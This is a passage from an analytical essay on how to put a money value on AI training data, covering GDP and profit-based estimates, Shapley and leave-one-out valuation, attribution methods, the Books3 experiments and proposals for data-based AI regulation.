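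Fernald accepts that barter matters but objects that the study never measures it. The study measures what data is worth to companies, then assumes that customers received something of equal value that GDP missed. But GDP can already include what customers receive. If a pharmacy sells loyalty card members two $10 bottles of shampoo for the price of one, statisticians record two bottles at $5 each and miss nothing. If a food company pays people $100 in cash to join a focus group, the accounts record whatever they spend it on. Dropping the assumption halves the estimate, to about 0.75% of GDP.

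The authors concede part of this, saying that assuming perfect competition surely overestimates barter, because a company with market power need not pass on the full value of the data. In another version, companies charge 26% more than cost and give customers about 79 cents for each dollar of data, which lowers the total by only about 0.1 percentage points. But that version still assumes that customers receive a discount that GDP misses, and Fernald has the better argument in objecting that nobody has shown this.

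Other economists have measured the value of free services directly, by asking people how much money they would accept to give them up. Fernald cites estimates of several percent of GDP. These estimates cover the value of maps and videos to their users, but not the value of the data those users provide.

According to Balsinde, Veldkamp has suggested getting better evidence by requiring companies to offer two prices, one that lets them keep the customer's data and one that obliges them to delete it. The difference between the prices would be an observable price for the data.

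Farboodi and Veldkamp's 3–6% counts the data once, so the comparable figure is 0.75%. Their estimate is four to eight times as large, even though the two studies share an author and a depreciation formula. Farboodi and Veldkamp also calibrated their model partly to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's cost-based estimate for 2003, and the bureau has since published estimates several times higher. They find that the effect of this starting point fades within about five years, but their estimate is not a fully independent check on the cost-based figures.

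### Is the public benchmark out of date?

Fernald would reduce even the 0.75%. The study measures private data as the gap between a company's own forecast and a forecast based on last year's revenue. Most companies announce their forecasts around February, when they and everybody else have already seen newer information, and the study counts all of that information as private data.

In 2008, for example, a forecast based on the revenue of 2007, a fairly normal year, was far too optimistic. Companies announced their forecasts early in 2008, when published figures for retail sales, orders and employment were already falling. The study finds a surge in private data that year. Bhutani and colleagues interpret it as companies producing more information in turbulent times, while Fernald thinks it mostly reflects the difference in dates between the 2007 revenue and the companies' forecasts.

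The authors call their benchmark conservative because it assumes that the public knows last year's conditions almost exactly. This is a fair answer to the criticism that they underrate old public information, but it does not account for information that appeared after the year ended. Fernald suggests using the public information available on the date of each forecast. For now, Fernald cuts the estimate by a third, to about 0.5% of GDP, and calls the size of this cut subjective.

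### Do managers' forecasts measure data?

Fernald also points out that Google's data is valuable for many reasons besides helping Google predict its own revenue. *Discussion of The Missing Value of Data* (Papanikolaou, 2026) quotes companies' descriptions of how they use data. The lender Affirm uses its data to price loans and says the data creates "a moat" around the business, and the payment company Klarna uses its data to train AI customer service agents. Neither use obviously makes a company better at forecasting revenue.

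Bhutani and colleagues answer that they use revenue forecasts only as an observable sign of how well a company predicts everything that affects its revenue. This is reasonable for a retailer deciding how much stock to order, but it works badly for training data because a set of expert answers can make a chatbot better at law without making its developer any better at predicting sales.

Managers' forecasts can also be wrong for reasons other than a lack of data. Papanikolaou cites a study of Italian companies whose managers reacted too little to new information and a study of American companies whose managers reacted too much. The method would treat both sets of managers as lacking data, even if they had plenty and used it badly.

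Good management may also explain part of the link between forecasts and profits, since competent managers tend to forecast well and make money for many reasons. After Papanikolaou raised this, the paper compared each company only with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference in management. This cut the estimated effect of forecasts on profits from 0.022% to 0.011%. Papanikolaou thinks the problem remains, because a new chief executive can improve both forecasts and profits. The solution would be to find cases where something outside a company's control changed its data, such as new privacy laws that cut off some companies' data more than others'.

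Papanikolaou's last objection is that companies care most about avoiding disasters, which the method doesn't account for. By its estimates, companies gained almost no new data in 2020, when their forecasts failed, but reliable information may have been worth most that year. Scaling the results to the median company also understates the very large errors that data might prevent. The authors leave to future research the possibility that some mistakes cost more than others.

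A company can also use data to take customers from its competitors, which raises its profits without adding to GDP. Bhutani and colleagues argue that their estimate partly allows for this, because the gains cancel out when companies take business from each other. But the gains cancel out only if the companies improve their forecasts at the same time. If only one improves, the method counts its extra profit as a gain to the economy.

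### How the estimate compares with costs

Fernald compares the adjusted 0.5% of GDP with other estimates for 2022. American organisations spent about 3% of GDP producing their own data, by the bureau's cost-based estimate. A European research project on intangible investment, which includes brands, training and the way companies organise themselves, implies that GDP leaves out about 9.5%. Fernald finds the 0.5% plausible next to these figures because forecasting is only one use of data.

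The 3% covers digital databases for every purpose, while the 0.5% covers the benefits of only one, so the figures don't show that companies spend six times as much on data as they get back. The two also overlap only partly, since a company can forecast well without digital data. Fernald notes that a century ago the retailer Sears-Roebuck was in effect a data company.

Bhutani and colleagues argue that their method is better than adding up costs. They found that companies in industries that employ more database and network specialists make smaller forecasting errors but do not earn higher gross profits. This evidence is weak because they had no employment figures for individual companies and used industry averages instead.

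### Working back from profits and share prices

Another way to value data is to start from the earnings or market value of data-rich companies and try to identify the part that comes from data. Ciuriak (2025), in *Enterprise Value and the Value of Data*, argues that what companies spend on collecting data reflects only a small part of its value, because the largest databases are never sold and their benefit appears only in their owners' profits. The physical assets of the most valuable American technology companies are only about 5% of their market value. Ciuriak also cites a calculation that puts the asset value of all Alphabet's research since its founding at $53 billion, far less than the company is worth.

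Ciuriak estimates the income from data as the part of the rise in corporate profits that patents and other traditional intellectual property do not explain. Corporate profits, broadly defined, rose from 20.2% of American GDP in 1980 to 25% in 2023. Ciuriak attributes the rise before 2010 to traditional intellectual property. After 2010, the income that American companies received from abroad for such property fell relative to GDP while profits kept rising, so Ciuriak infers that something else was responsible and assigns the unexplained part to data. That part is 2.2% of GDP, or $610 billion a year, nearly half of the rise in the profit share since 1980.

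Ciuriak calls this a back-of-the-envelope estimate and lists reasons for doubt. American companies moved intellectual property to tax havens, especially Ireland, which reduced their recorded income from abroad for reasons unrelated to data. Some of the $610 billion probably came from algorithms, and data may have made other assets more profitable. The calculation also depends on how much income from abroad fell, which Ciuriak puts at nearly four-fifths of its earlier rise in one place and at 38% in another.

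Dividing $610 billion by a 10% return values the stock of data at $6.1 trillion. This applies the formula V = D ÷ (r + δ) with δ set to zero, which assumes that existing data will earn the same income forever. If that income fell by a third a year, the value would be only $1.4 trillion.

The basic difficulty is separating the value of data from that of software, because each is worth little without the other. Suppose an app earns $10 million a year, but would earn $2 million without its data and $1 million without its software. By the with-and-without method, the data is worth $8 million a year and the software $9 million, a total of $17 million that exceeds the app's income. A valuer who instead subtracts the software's $9 million from the income and attributes the rest to the data values the data at $1 million. Both calculations are arithmetically correct. They give different results because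 the income has no natural division between data and software.

The same problem arises with staff. Ciuriak accepts that companies earn some return on training and reorganisation, but argues that most of the income belongs to data because data is the scarce asset. This is an assertion, and one could also claim that good engineers are the scarce asset.

Some economists have tried to separate the two by looking at hiring. If a company employs many analysts, it presumably has enough data to keep them productive, so its hiring and wages indicate how much data it has. Balsinde reports that Simona Abis and Veldkamp used this method and found that the value of organised data grew by 30% between 2015 and 2018. They attributed roughly a third of the growth each to more data, more analysts and better use of AI.

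Profits also include what companies gain from market power. Ciuriak's list of ways to make money from data includes charging each customer the most they will pay and knowing things the other side of a deal does not. Both add to the private value of data but not to its social value.

The method is even harder to apply to a company that makes no profit. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that Anthropic's share prospectus showed a net loss of $80.7 billion. A company can make a loss and still have valuable data. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, a new company may sell at a loss for a while because the sales bring in data that will make it profitable later, which they compare with Amazon's early years. But nobody can work out the value of Anthropic's data from its loss, or from a share price that also reflects its staff, software and investors' hopes.

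### What income could show about an AI developer

An AI developer is in a better position than most companies to find out what it would have earned without a dataset. It could train a model with and without the dataset, offer each version to a random group of customers, and compare how much each group spends.

Suppose a developer earns $2 billion a year from a programming assistant, and customers who get a version trained on a commissioned dataset of programming tasks renew 1% more often. The extra renewals bring in about $20 million a year, or $12 million after the $8 million cost of serving the extra customers. If that income falls by 76% a year because competitors catch up, and the discount rate is 10%, the dataset is worth $12 million ÷ (0.10 + 0.76), or about $14 million. That is the most the developer should have paid for it.

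This works only for datasets that make a measurable difference. If 90% of customers normally renew, the developer could reliably detect a 1% increase in renewals with about 17,000 customers in each group. To detect the 0.003% increase that the invented archive might add, it would need about two billion in each group. The income approach can therefore value a large licence or a big order of commissioned data, but not a single newspaper or writer.

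Outsiders would need several disclosures to make the same calculation. The total revenue in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its share prospectus, does not show how much each dataset earned. Revenue by product would help, because a dataset of programming tasks mostly affects the products programmers pay for. Anthropic has no plans to sell advertising, according to Rijo, so its data presumably earns money mainly by improving the company's paid products.

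Revenue by product would still not be enough to estimate the value of data, because a new model usually combines new data with more computing power and better training methods. Outsiders would also need the results of tests with and without particular datasets, showing the effect on both customers and test scores, and the cost of serving the extra customers.

Developers have a commercial reason to keep these results private. A newspaper that knew its archive was worth $2.3 million to a developer would have little reason to accept $500,000 for it.

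## Measuring what one source adds to a model

A developer may be able to measure what a source, such as an archive, adds to its model even if it cannot measure the effect on its revenue. Computer scientists choose a measure of performance, such as the share of exam questions that a model answers correctly, and estimate how much it differs between training with the source and training without it. That difference must then be converted into money to give the source's economic value.

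That last step is usually missing. Researchers mostly want to find mislabelled examples or choose better training data, and a score is enough for that. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, do go as far as a price. They give each source a score between 0 and 1 and set:

price = base price per token × number of tokens × (1 + β × score)

The constant β sets how much the score affects the price. If β is 1, the best possible source earns twice as much per token as the worst, and a source that makes the model worse still earns the base price. The measurement only adjusts the base price, which has to come from somewhere else.

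### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

Suppose a developer has three sources (all the figures are invented). A and B are near-copies, like two newspapers that print the same agency reports, and C is a set of court records. The developer trains a model on every combination and tests each one:

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| A alone, or B alone | 60 |
| C alone | 20 |
| A and B | 70 |
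| C with either A or B | 90 |
| A, B and C | 100 |

The leave-one-out value of a source is the performance lost by removing that source and keeping all the others. Removing A lowers the score from 100 to 90, so A is worth 10. B is also worth 10. Removing only C lowers the score to 70, so C is worth 30. The three values add up to 50, which leaves half the model's score unassigned because A and B can largely substitute for each other. Removing both would lower the score by 80.

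The Shapley value averages a source's contribution over every order in which the sources can be added, and three sources have six possible orders. A comes first in two of them and contributes 60 each time. It contributes 10 when it comes second after B, 70 when it comes second after C, and 10 in each of the two orders where it comes last. These total 220, for an average of 36.7. B has the same average. C contributes 20 in the two orders where it comes first and 30 in the other four, for an average of 26.7. The three values add up to 100.

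For any number of sources n, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is each group of sources that excludes source i, |S| is the number of sources in the group, and v is the score. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the sources in S come before i. If i is A and S contains only B, that share is 1! × 1! ÷ 3!, or one order in six. The second bracket is what i adds to the group's score.

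A leave-one-out value measures what a developer would lose by dropping one source and keeping the rest. If the three licences came up for renewal separately, the developer should pay most for C. But it can't safely add these values. If it dropped both A and B because each seemed worth only 10, it would lose 80.

Shapley values are better for dividing a sum that is already fixed. They add up to the whole, give equal contributors equal shares, and give nothing to a source that never adds anything, which is why some researchers would use them to pay creators. They are a poor guide to what happens when a source leaves. A's Shapley value is 36.7, but the developer would lose 10 without A. The two methods also rank the sources differently, with C first by leave-one-out and last by Shapley value.

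### Shortcuts

An exact Shapley value requires a score for every combination of sources. With n sources there are 2ⁿ combinations, and each except the empty one needs its own trained model. That is nearly 17 million models for 24 sources and more than 10³⁰ for 100. Leave-one-out values need only one model per source and one trained on everything, but even that is infeasible for a corpus drawn from millions of websites.

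The simplest shortcut is to sample a few random orders, add the sources in each order, measure what each source contributes when it is added, and average the results. Xu and colleagues use 64 orders, which for ten sources could still mean 640 training runs. That many runs are feasible because they train a small statistical classifier that sorts texts into two classes, as a proxy for a language model.

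The stand-in is only useful if it ranks sources in the same order as the large model would. Xu and colleagues found strong agreement between each source's estimated contribution and its usefulness, but they calculated both from the same classifier, which they acknowledge tests only whether the procedure is self-consistent. To predict the effect on a larger model, they divide each contribution by the ratio of the models' scales raised to the power 0.28, an exponent they call a practical default. By that rule, a model a thousand times larger would get about 14% of the benefit.

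Other methods avoid retraining by looking at how the model learns. These data attribution methods estimate how much particular training data influenced a model or one of its outputs. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. For each training example, the training software calculates a gradient, which is a list of the directions to move each parameter to predict that example better. Attribution methods compare the gradient of a training example with the gradient of a test question. If the two point in similar directions, learning from the example should have helped with the question. Influence functions, the classic version, add a correction for how the parameters interact.

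Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* that storing the gradients of 10,000 examples for a model with 7 billion parameters would take about 140 terabytes. To save space, they keep and compress only the part of the gradients that belongs to the model's last layer, where they found the signal is concentrated.

Developers can also make the comparison while the model trains. In-Run Data Shapley credits each example for what it contributed to the actual training run, so the developer doesn't have to train extra models. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents software that collects gradients during an ordinary training run without changes to the training code. However, scores from a single run depend partly on the order in which the examples arrive. If a model has already learned something from one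 article, a near-copy that arrives later will seem to teach it very little.

In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues at Google (2026) put a record into the prompt of a finished model as a worked example and measure whether this raises the probability the model assigns to the right answer to a similar question. They repeat this with the 15 most similar records for each question and never update the model.

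| Shortcut | Largest model | Reported cost | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 random orders (Xu and colleagues) | Small text classifier | Up to 64 training runs per source | Agrees with results from the same classifier |
| Gradients of the last layer (Ran and colleagues) | 32 billion parameters | 28 to 112 times less storage than an earlier method | Finds examples that researchers planted |
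| Gradients, during or after training (Liu and colleagues) | 110 billion parameters | Four graphics chips, at 3.2 times the speed of the fastest rival software | Better balance of accuracy and cost than rivals |
| Records in the prompt (Song and colleagues) | 9 billion parameters | 9.7 chip-hours for 160,800 records | Correlation of 0.66 with a sampled Shapley value |

These results are weaker evidence than they seem that the methods can value a whole corpus. Liu and colleagues' speed test scored 512 passages of 512 tokens each, or about 262,000 tokens. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens is some 57 million times larger. Ran and colleagues showed that their method can find planted examples and tell good text from bad, and a model that continued training on the text it picked did much better than one trained on other methods' choices. That is useful, but predicting how far a test score would fall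 without a particular publisher's text is a different task.

The Google method has the clearest accuracy figure. Its ranking of the records had an average correlation of 0.66 with the ranking by sampled Shapley value, where 1 would be an exact match. The correlation between two halves of the sample was itself only 0.73, so there was little room to do better. The method also took little compute. A gradient method would have taken 100.5 chip-hours on the same records, and a Shapley estimate based on retraining would have taken at least 2,600. However, both rankings measure how much a record helps as an example in a prompt, which may differ from how much it helps in training. The best evidence that the scores also apply to training is that models improved slightly, by 0.5–0.6%, when Song and colleagues repaired or removed the records that the method flagged and then trained again.

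Some shortcuts fail. Song and colleagues also tested an older one, which values a record by how well its label matches those of similar texts, and found almost no correlation (0.0003) with the sampled Shapley value. In Xu and colleagues' small experiments, influence functions tended to rank sources in the opposite order to the removal tests in several subject areas. The obvious way to check any of these methods is to retrain a large model without the source, which is what they are meant to avoid. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) describes attribution for language models as still largely unsolved.

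### What happens as contributors multiply

A mathematical analysis from July 2026 avoids the calculation in another way, by working out what the Shapley value must look like when there are very many sources. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, keep one source fixed and add others drawn at random from the same population. Its value gets close to:

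(size of the source ÷ average size) × c × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(I − 1)) ÷ I

I is the number of sources, and c measures how far the source pulls the overall mix of data in a direction that improves the model. The sum of fractions grows slowly, roughly as the logarithm of I, so the value of a single source falls almost in inverse proportion to the number of sources. The last part of the formula is about 0.0075 with 1,000 sources and about 0.000014 with a million, or 520 times smaller.

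Because c measures how far a source departs from the average source, its size-weighted values sum to zero across all sources. A source that closely resembles the rest has a c near zero, and its value shrinks even faster than the formula suggests. A source that shifts the mix in the wrong direction has a negative value.

Small values are hard to estimate because an error that is negligible for a large contributor can exceed the entire value of a small one. Tamine and colleagues show that sampling stays accurate if the number of random orders grows faster than I² ÷ (log I)², where I is the number of sources. This expression equals about 21,000 for 1,000 sources and about 5 billion for a million. It gives a growth rate, not the exact number of orders needed, and it is cautious, since errors in their simulations fell faster than the theory predicted.

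The analysis makes the strong assumption that performance depends only on the mix of the data. Under that assumption, doubling a corpus without changing its mix would add nothing, but real language models improve with more text. The simulations used artificial data from at most 3,500 contributors, each with no more than 50 data points. Tamine and colleagues say that their assumptions don't cover everything that happens in practice, especially complex training procedures. The formula is therefore a reason to expect tiny values for individual contributors to a large corpus, but not a way to calculate them.

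### Experiments on books and websites

*Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025), the best-known study of a real source, tested finished commercial models instead of training new ones. It examined Books3, a collection of about 196,000 pirated books that a programmer had compiled for training language models. Jia and Nagaraj took 12,916 books, of which 6,349 were in Books3. They blanked out a name in each of about 100 short passages per book and asked six models to guess it. The passages give few clues, and people score about 0% on similar tests. No model averaged more than 17%.

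Simply comparing models' performance on books inside and outside Books3 would be misleading, because the books in Books3 may be better known, and models could have been trained on text about them from other sources. Jia and Nagaraj used publication dates to address this problem. Books3 contains unusually many books from the early 2010s, probably because the pirate library behind it was most active then. A book's publication year therefore affects its chance of being in the collection, and they argue that, after allowing for popularity, the year should not otherwise affect models' performance on the book.

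Jia and Nagaraj estimated that a book's inclusion in Books3 raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 by 2.8 percentage points (23% of its average score) and that of GPT-4o by 2.3 points (21%). The gain was 7–9% of the average score for Claude, Gemini and the larger of two Llama models, and the smaller Llama model showed no gain. Gains were larger for obscure books than for popular ones, whose contents also appear in reviews and summaries. Jia and Nagaraj conclude that they can refute the claim that any single source has a negligible effect.

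The publication-date method is clever but imperfect. A book from 2022 had less time than one from 2012 to be quoted and discussed online before the models were trained, and adjusting for the number of reviews may not fully correct for that. Jia and Nagaraj also had to infer that most of the models were trained on Books3, because only Llama's use of it is confirmed.

Sag raises a more basic objection in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, a critique of the study. Earlier researchers designed the name-guessing test to find out which books a model had memorised, and Sag argues that it shows almost nothing about whether the model can summarise, translate or reason. Sag is right, and the objection undermines the study's claim about performance in general. But some customers want a model to know what is in a particular book or newspaper, and for them recall is part of the product.

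In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit brought by 13 authors, an expert witness for Meta found that a single book changed a model's results on standard tests by less than 0.06%, which the expert called "a meaningless change no different from noise". In an April 2025 blog post, Vincent quotes this finding from a magazine report. Meta argued in its *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) that the authors' books had "insignificant and indeterminable economic value as training data", and that nobody would negotiate hundreds of thousands of licences for items worth so little.

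By contrast, one Meta employee had called books the best resource the team could think of, and Meta's head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms* (2025), the judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California described books as especially valuable training data because they are long, consistent and well written, and so teach a model to keep track of more text at once.

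Newer experiments have removed whole categories of text. *Stacked from One* (2026), a paper on helping models to handle longer documents, continued training a model with and without Books3 and found that it predicted text less accurately without the books. The paper suggests that expert writers produce cleaner and better-organised text than most other sources. The test favoured books to some extent, since it covered passages of up to 128,000 tokens and few other sources contain text that long.

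Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained models on web-scale data with and without the websites that opt out of AI crawling. They called the difference in performance the data compliance gap. The gap was close to zero for general knowledge, but models trained without the major publishers did worse in specialist fields such as biomedicine.

### Why a library can matter when each book seems worthless

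Meta's two positions are compatible, partly because of arithmetic. If the 196,000 books in Books3 together raised a model's test score by 5 points out of 100 (an invented figure), the average book would add 0.000026 points. If chance alone moved the score by 0.05 points from one training run to the next, a single comparison would clearly show the effect of the whole collection. To detect the effect of one book reliably, a researcher would need to train about 60 million models with it and 60 million without it.

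The expert's 0.06% is therefore best read as the limit of what the test could detect. It can't be what a typical book adds, because 196,000 books that each added 0.06% would together improve the model by more than 11,000%.

The other reason is overlap between sources. Removing one crime novel barely affects the model because it learns much the same things from thousands of others, just as B made up for the loss of A in the earlier example. Removing all of them would take away whatever they have in common. Leave-one-out tests on single items miss this shared contribution completely, however precise they are.

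The result therefore depends on how many items the experimenter removes at once. Vincent argues that no technical method can determine the right number. The 0.06% matters only if every author negotiates alone, while all the world's writers acting together could claim credit for the whole model. Vincent would measure groups in between, such as individual publishers or whole industries, because they could plausibly bargain. In the three-source example, the owners of A and B could each threaten to take away 10 points, but together they could threaten to take away 80.

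The invented newspaper archive is in the same position as a single book. Its 160 million words would make up about 0.001% of a corpus of 15 trillion words, so no removal test could find its effect on general performance. Without a measurement, the simplest assumption is that every word contributes equally. If the developer set aside $1 billion for everyone whose text is in the corpus (also invented), the archive's share would be:

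160 million ÷ 15 trillion × $1 billion = $10,667

That is about $10,700, or 5 cents an article. The Shapley value gives identical contributors equal shares, so it produces this equal split if words are interchangeable. Leave-one-out would give less, about $4,300 if the last word is worth 40% of the average, as in the earlier illustration of diminishing returns.

Both figures depend on the size of the pool, which did not come from any test, and on the archive's words being of average usefulness. If each word were 100 times as useful as a typical word, the archive's share would be about $1.07 million. The words might be that useful on a test about the town the newspaper covers, but almost certainly not on a mathematics test.

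### How the results go wrong

The choice of test can completely change a source's measured value, as it did for the websites that Fan and colleagues removed. A developer that sells a medical assistant and one that sells a programming assistant would therefore both be right to value the same journals differently. A single published score for a source doesn't show these differences.

A source's value also depends on the data the developer already has. In the three-source example, A adds 10 points for a developer that holds B and C, but 70 points for one that holds only C. Jia and Nagaraj's finding on obscure books fits this pattern. The value may also change for the same developer a year later, when it holds more data.

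Random variation between training runs affects every small estimate. Vincent points to a machine-learning researcher's comment that the 0.06% figure can't be interpreted without knowing the variance between experiments. If a developer tested 1,000 worthless sources once each, chance alone would make about half of them look useful. Estimates also depend on the size of the model, the length of training and the details of the test.

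Sellers can also manipulate the scores, most easily by copying data. Tamine and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Diehl and Wilson whose title calls the family of methods that includes the Shapley value "arbitrary and gameable". Suppose, using new invented figures, that A and C score 60 each alone and 80 together. Each has a Shapley value of 40. If A's owner registers an exact copy of A as a separate source, C's value drops to 33.3 and A's owner collects 46.7. If A's owner registers nine identical sources in all, A's owner gets 56 and C's owner gets 24, although the model has learned nothing new.

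Leave-one-out values have the opposite problem. Each copy of A is worth zero because the other copies can replace it. A's owner therefore gains nothing by copying it, but a rival could reduce A's value to zero by submitting a copy. Deleting exact duplicates before the calculation solves the simplest cases, but paraphrases are harder to catch, and language models can write them very cheaply.

A seller who knows the test can inflate the result even more by planting the test's questions and answers in the data, so that the source seems to improve the model greatly. Keeping the test secret helps prevent this. Methods like Ran and colleagues' might also expose some of the planted data, since they can trace a suspicious answer back to the examples that caused it.

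The developer also has opportunities to skew the measurement. It chooses the test, holds the data and the model, and benefits from a low score if it has to pay for the source. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement because, as Wührl and colleagues point out, commercial AI services don't disclose what they trained on. Xu and colleagues propose tamper-evident records of the data and the valuation, which would show whether anybody had altered them later. They concede that such records would not prove that the developer had done the calculation correctly.

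## Using data values to regulate AI development

Most rules for the largest AI models cover models based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train them. Some researchers want regulators to consider training data as well, because data largely determines what a model can do. Their proposals seldom mention money, but some would require a monetary value for the data to determine which companies and sales a rule covers.

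### The case against counting only size

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why thresholds based on model size fail. One is that governments disagree about where to set them. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations, while President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10²⁶. By outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train and Google's Gemini 1.5 about 5 × 10²⁵, so both exceeded only the EU threshold.

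Another reason is that developers keep finding ways to do the same work with less computing. In under a year, for example, image-recognition models improved from 81.8% to 84.4% on a standard test while using 42% fewer operations. This is weak evidence about the legal thresholds, however, because the 42% refers to operations used to classify one image, while the thresholds count operations used in training.

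Gupta and colleagues also point out that small models can beat large ones at particular tasks. A specialist model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 out of 100 at marking out objects in pictures, against 73.4 for a non-specialist Google model with 3 billion. The comparison shows that a size threshold can miss dangerous specialist models, but it doesn't show that size is unimportant for general ability.

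Gupta and colleagues would regulate AI through its training data. Many countries already have laws on personal information, classified material and images of child abuse, and regulators could apply these to training data without creating new categories of model. Developers would also document their datasets in a standard format. Gupta and colleagues warn that a few harmful documents can matter even in a huge corpus, because models are more likely to memorise unusual examples than typical ones.

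Their argument also shows a limit of data rules. They describe a model that reads introductory physics and chemistry textbooks and works out how to build a toy rocket. If a model can combine harmless sources into something sensitive, no list of forbidden datasets will be complete.

### Rules along the supply chain

Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, propose five rules for the people who produce, sell and use training data:

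| Rule | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Canary tokens | Producers hide a unique string in hazardous documents and register it with a regulator. Developers must search their data for registered strings and leave those documents out. |
| Filtering | Developers remove harmful material before training, using criteria set by government safety agencies, and auditors check the result. |
| Reporting | Developers and data vendors tell a government auditor the size, sources and make-up of their datasets. |
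| Security | Developers protect datasets as carefully as they protect the finished model. |
| Customer checks | Vendors verify who is buying, as banks do. |

Regulators would start with canary tokens, add reporting and customer checks, and impose filtering and security only if necessary.

Canary tokens are easy to add to documents, but they depend on developers wanting to comply. Anyone who copies a document can delete its token, and a thief who obtains the register of tokens can use it to find the documents.

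To spare small companies, the reporting duty would apply only above "some monetary threshold for frontier model training". Vendors would check customers' identities only for transactions above a size that regulators would set. Hausenloy and colleagues don't suggest an amount for either threshold, or say whether the first should count spending on data, computing or both.

### Data compared with computing power

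An input is easy to govern if inspectors can see it, sellers can withhold it, a few companies control the supply, and everyone measures it the same way. Computing power meets all four conditions fairly well, but data does worse, and how much worse depends on the type of data.

| | Computing power | Scraped text | Licensed collections | Commissioned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Needs large buildings and special chips | Fits on ordinary hard drives | Contracts exist, often with secret terms | Invoices and payroll records exist |
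| Excludable | Chip makers and cloud companies can refuse to sell | Hardly, once public | Yes, until the buyer has a copy | Yes, until the buyer has a copy |
| Concentrated | A few chip makers | Millions of writers, few large collectors | Few buyers, many sellers | A few large suppliers |
| Countable | Operations | Words or tokens | Fees, which often cover other things too | Fees, hours or items |

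Commissioned data is the type of training data most like computing power as a target for regulation. Suppliers know their customers, have payment records and could refuse an order. They could check customers much as banks do, and there would be few enough of them for a regulator to supervise. The same check wouldn't work for scraped text, because it has no seller.

Licensed collections fall in between. Regulators could demand the contracts, but the same newspaper archive may also be available from pirates or old web crawls.

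Regulators can currently see little of this. Stella Biderman, who co-authored one of the filtering experiments described below, told Fortune in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that AI companies avoid revealing details of their pre-training for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks.

Rules based on computing power have weaknesses too. Hausenloy and colleagues note that regulators cannot reliably monitor what a data centre's chips are doing once it has been built. The number of operations in a training run also does not show what the model learned, whereas a description of the training data does. Regulators could therefore use computing power to identify developers worth inspecting and training data to decide what to look for.

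### A spending threshold

A rule could require any developer that spends more than a set amount on data to report to a regulator. It would have to count actual payments, because other ways of valuing data give results that differ too much. The hypothetical newspaper archive would exceed a $5 million threshold if valued at the $60 million its original journalism cost, but not at the $342,000 it would cost to retype, the $2.3 million it might earn one developer, or its $10,700 share of a pool. At licence prices, it could be above or below the threshold.

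A threshold based on payments for data would not count scraped text. If the law covered developers that spent over $50 million a year on data, a developer that copied 15 trillion words from the web and paid for none would be exempt, while a smaller company that paid photographers $60 million for pictures of crops would have to report. Developers could also get below the threshold by employing the experts who produce their data, or by paying publishers in credits for AI services. Auditors would learn little from company accounts, since developers can record data spending under research or software.

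The main objection is that the price of data doesn't reflect how dangerous it is. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on sensitive biological topics from a model's training data, then tested whether an attacker could restore the knowledge by training the model further on specialist text. That text came from a research dataset that is free to registered users. By contrast, Amazon pays the New York Times $20–25 million a year for news, recipes and sport.

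Spending on data is a worse guide to a model's general ability than computing power is, because the largest part of most developers' data costs them almost nothing. Computing power doesn't track danger closely either, as Gupta and colleagues argue, but it is at least a rough guide to general ability, and regulators use it.

When a developer commissions training data, the invoice's description of the data is more useful to regulators than the price. If a developer orders 1,000 practice environments in which a model learns to break into computer networks, an inspector who reads the invoice learns what ability the developer is trying to build, months before anyone can test the model. Regulators could require these descriptions from developers who spend above a threshold. For sensitive subjects, they should require them from any developer, even for a small order.

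### Concentration and tax

Regulators might also use money values to find where supply is concentrated, so they know whom to inspect. This works moderately well for commissioned data. Mercor, Surge AI and Handshake together have 27–40% of the market, if the rival supplier's estimate of the market's size is right. The range is wide because nobody has a reliable figure for that size. A reporting duty for suppliers would provide one.

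Revenue is a misleading measure of the importance of free data. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, gives away an enormous archive of web pages that many developers use for pre-training. It would hardly appear in sales figures, yet removing certain pages from the archive could affect more models than any commercial licence. Counting how many developers use each source would show this influence.

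A data value has even more problems as a tax base. A tax needs an amount that taxpayers and officials can both verify, and scraped text has no sale price to check. Officials could instead use replacement cost, meaning what it would cost to pay people to write the text, but the result depends heavily on the assumed wage. Kandpal and Raffel's rate of a fifth of a cent a word assumes $3.85 an hour. At that rate, a corpus of 15 trillion words would be worth about $32 billion, and a 1% tax would raise $320 million. If officials assumed $50 an hour, the same developer would owe $4.2 billion, so taxpayers would likely challenge the wage in court.

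A tax on purchases of commissioned data would be easier to collect. At 5%, it would raise about $200 million a year from the three suppliers' customers. But it would tax developers who pay people for data and exempt those who copy it, which seems backwards. A government that only wants revenue from AI developers could tax their profits or sales, which they already report.

### What it costs to remove hazardous data

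Estimates of data's monetary value are most useful for estimating what a restriction would cost. When a regulator bans a category of data, developers lose that category's leave-one-out value, which is the difference between a model's value with the category and without it. An experiment that removes the whole category also measures what its documents contribute together, which tests on single books miss.

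Several groups ran such experiments in 2025 and 2026. Most used a harmless subject, such as medicine, as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge.

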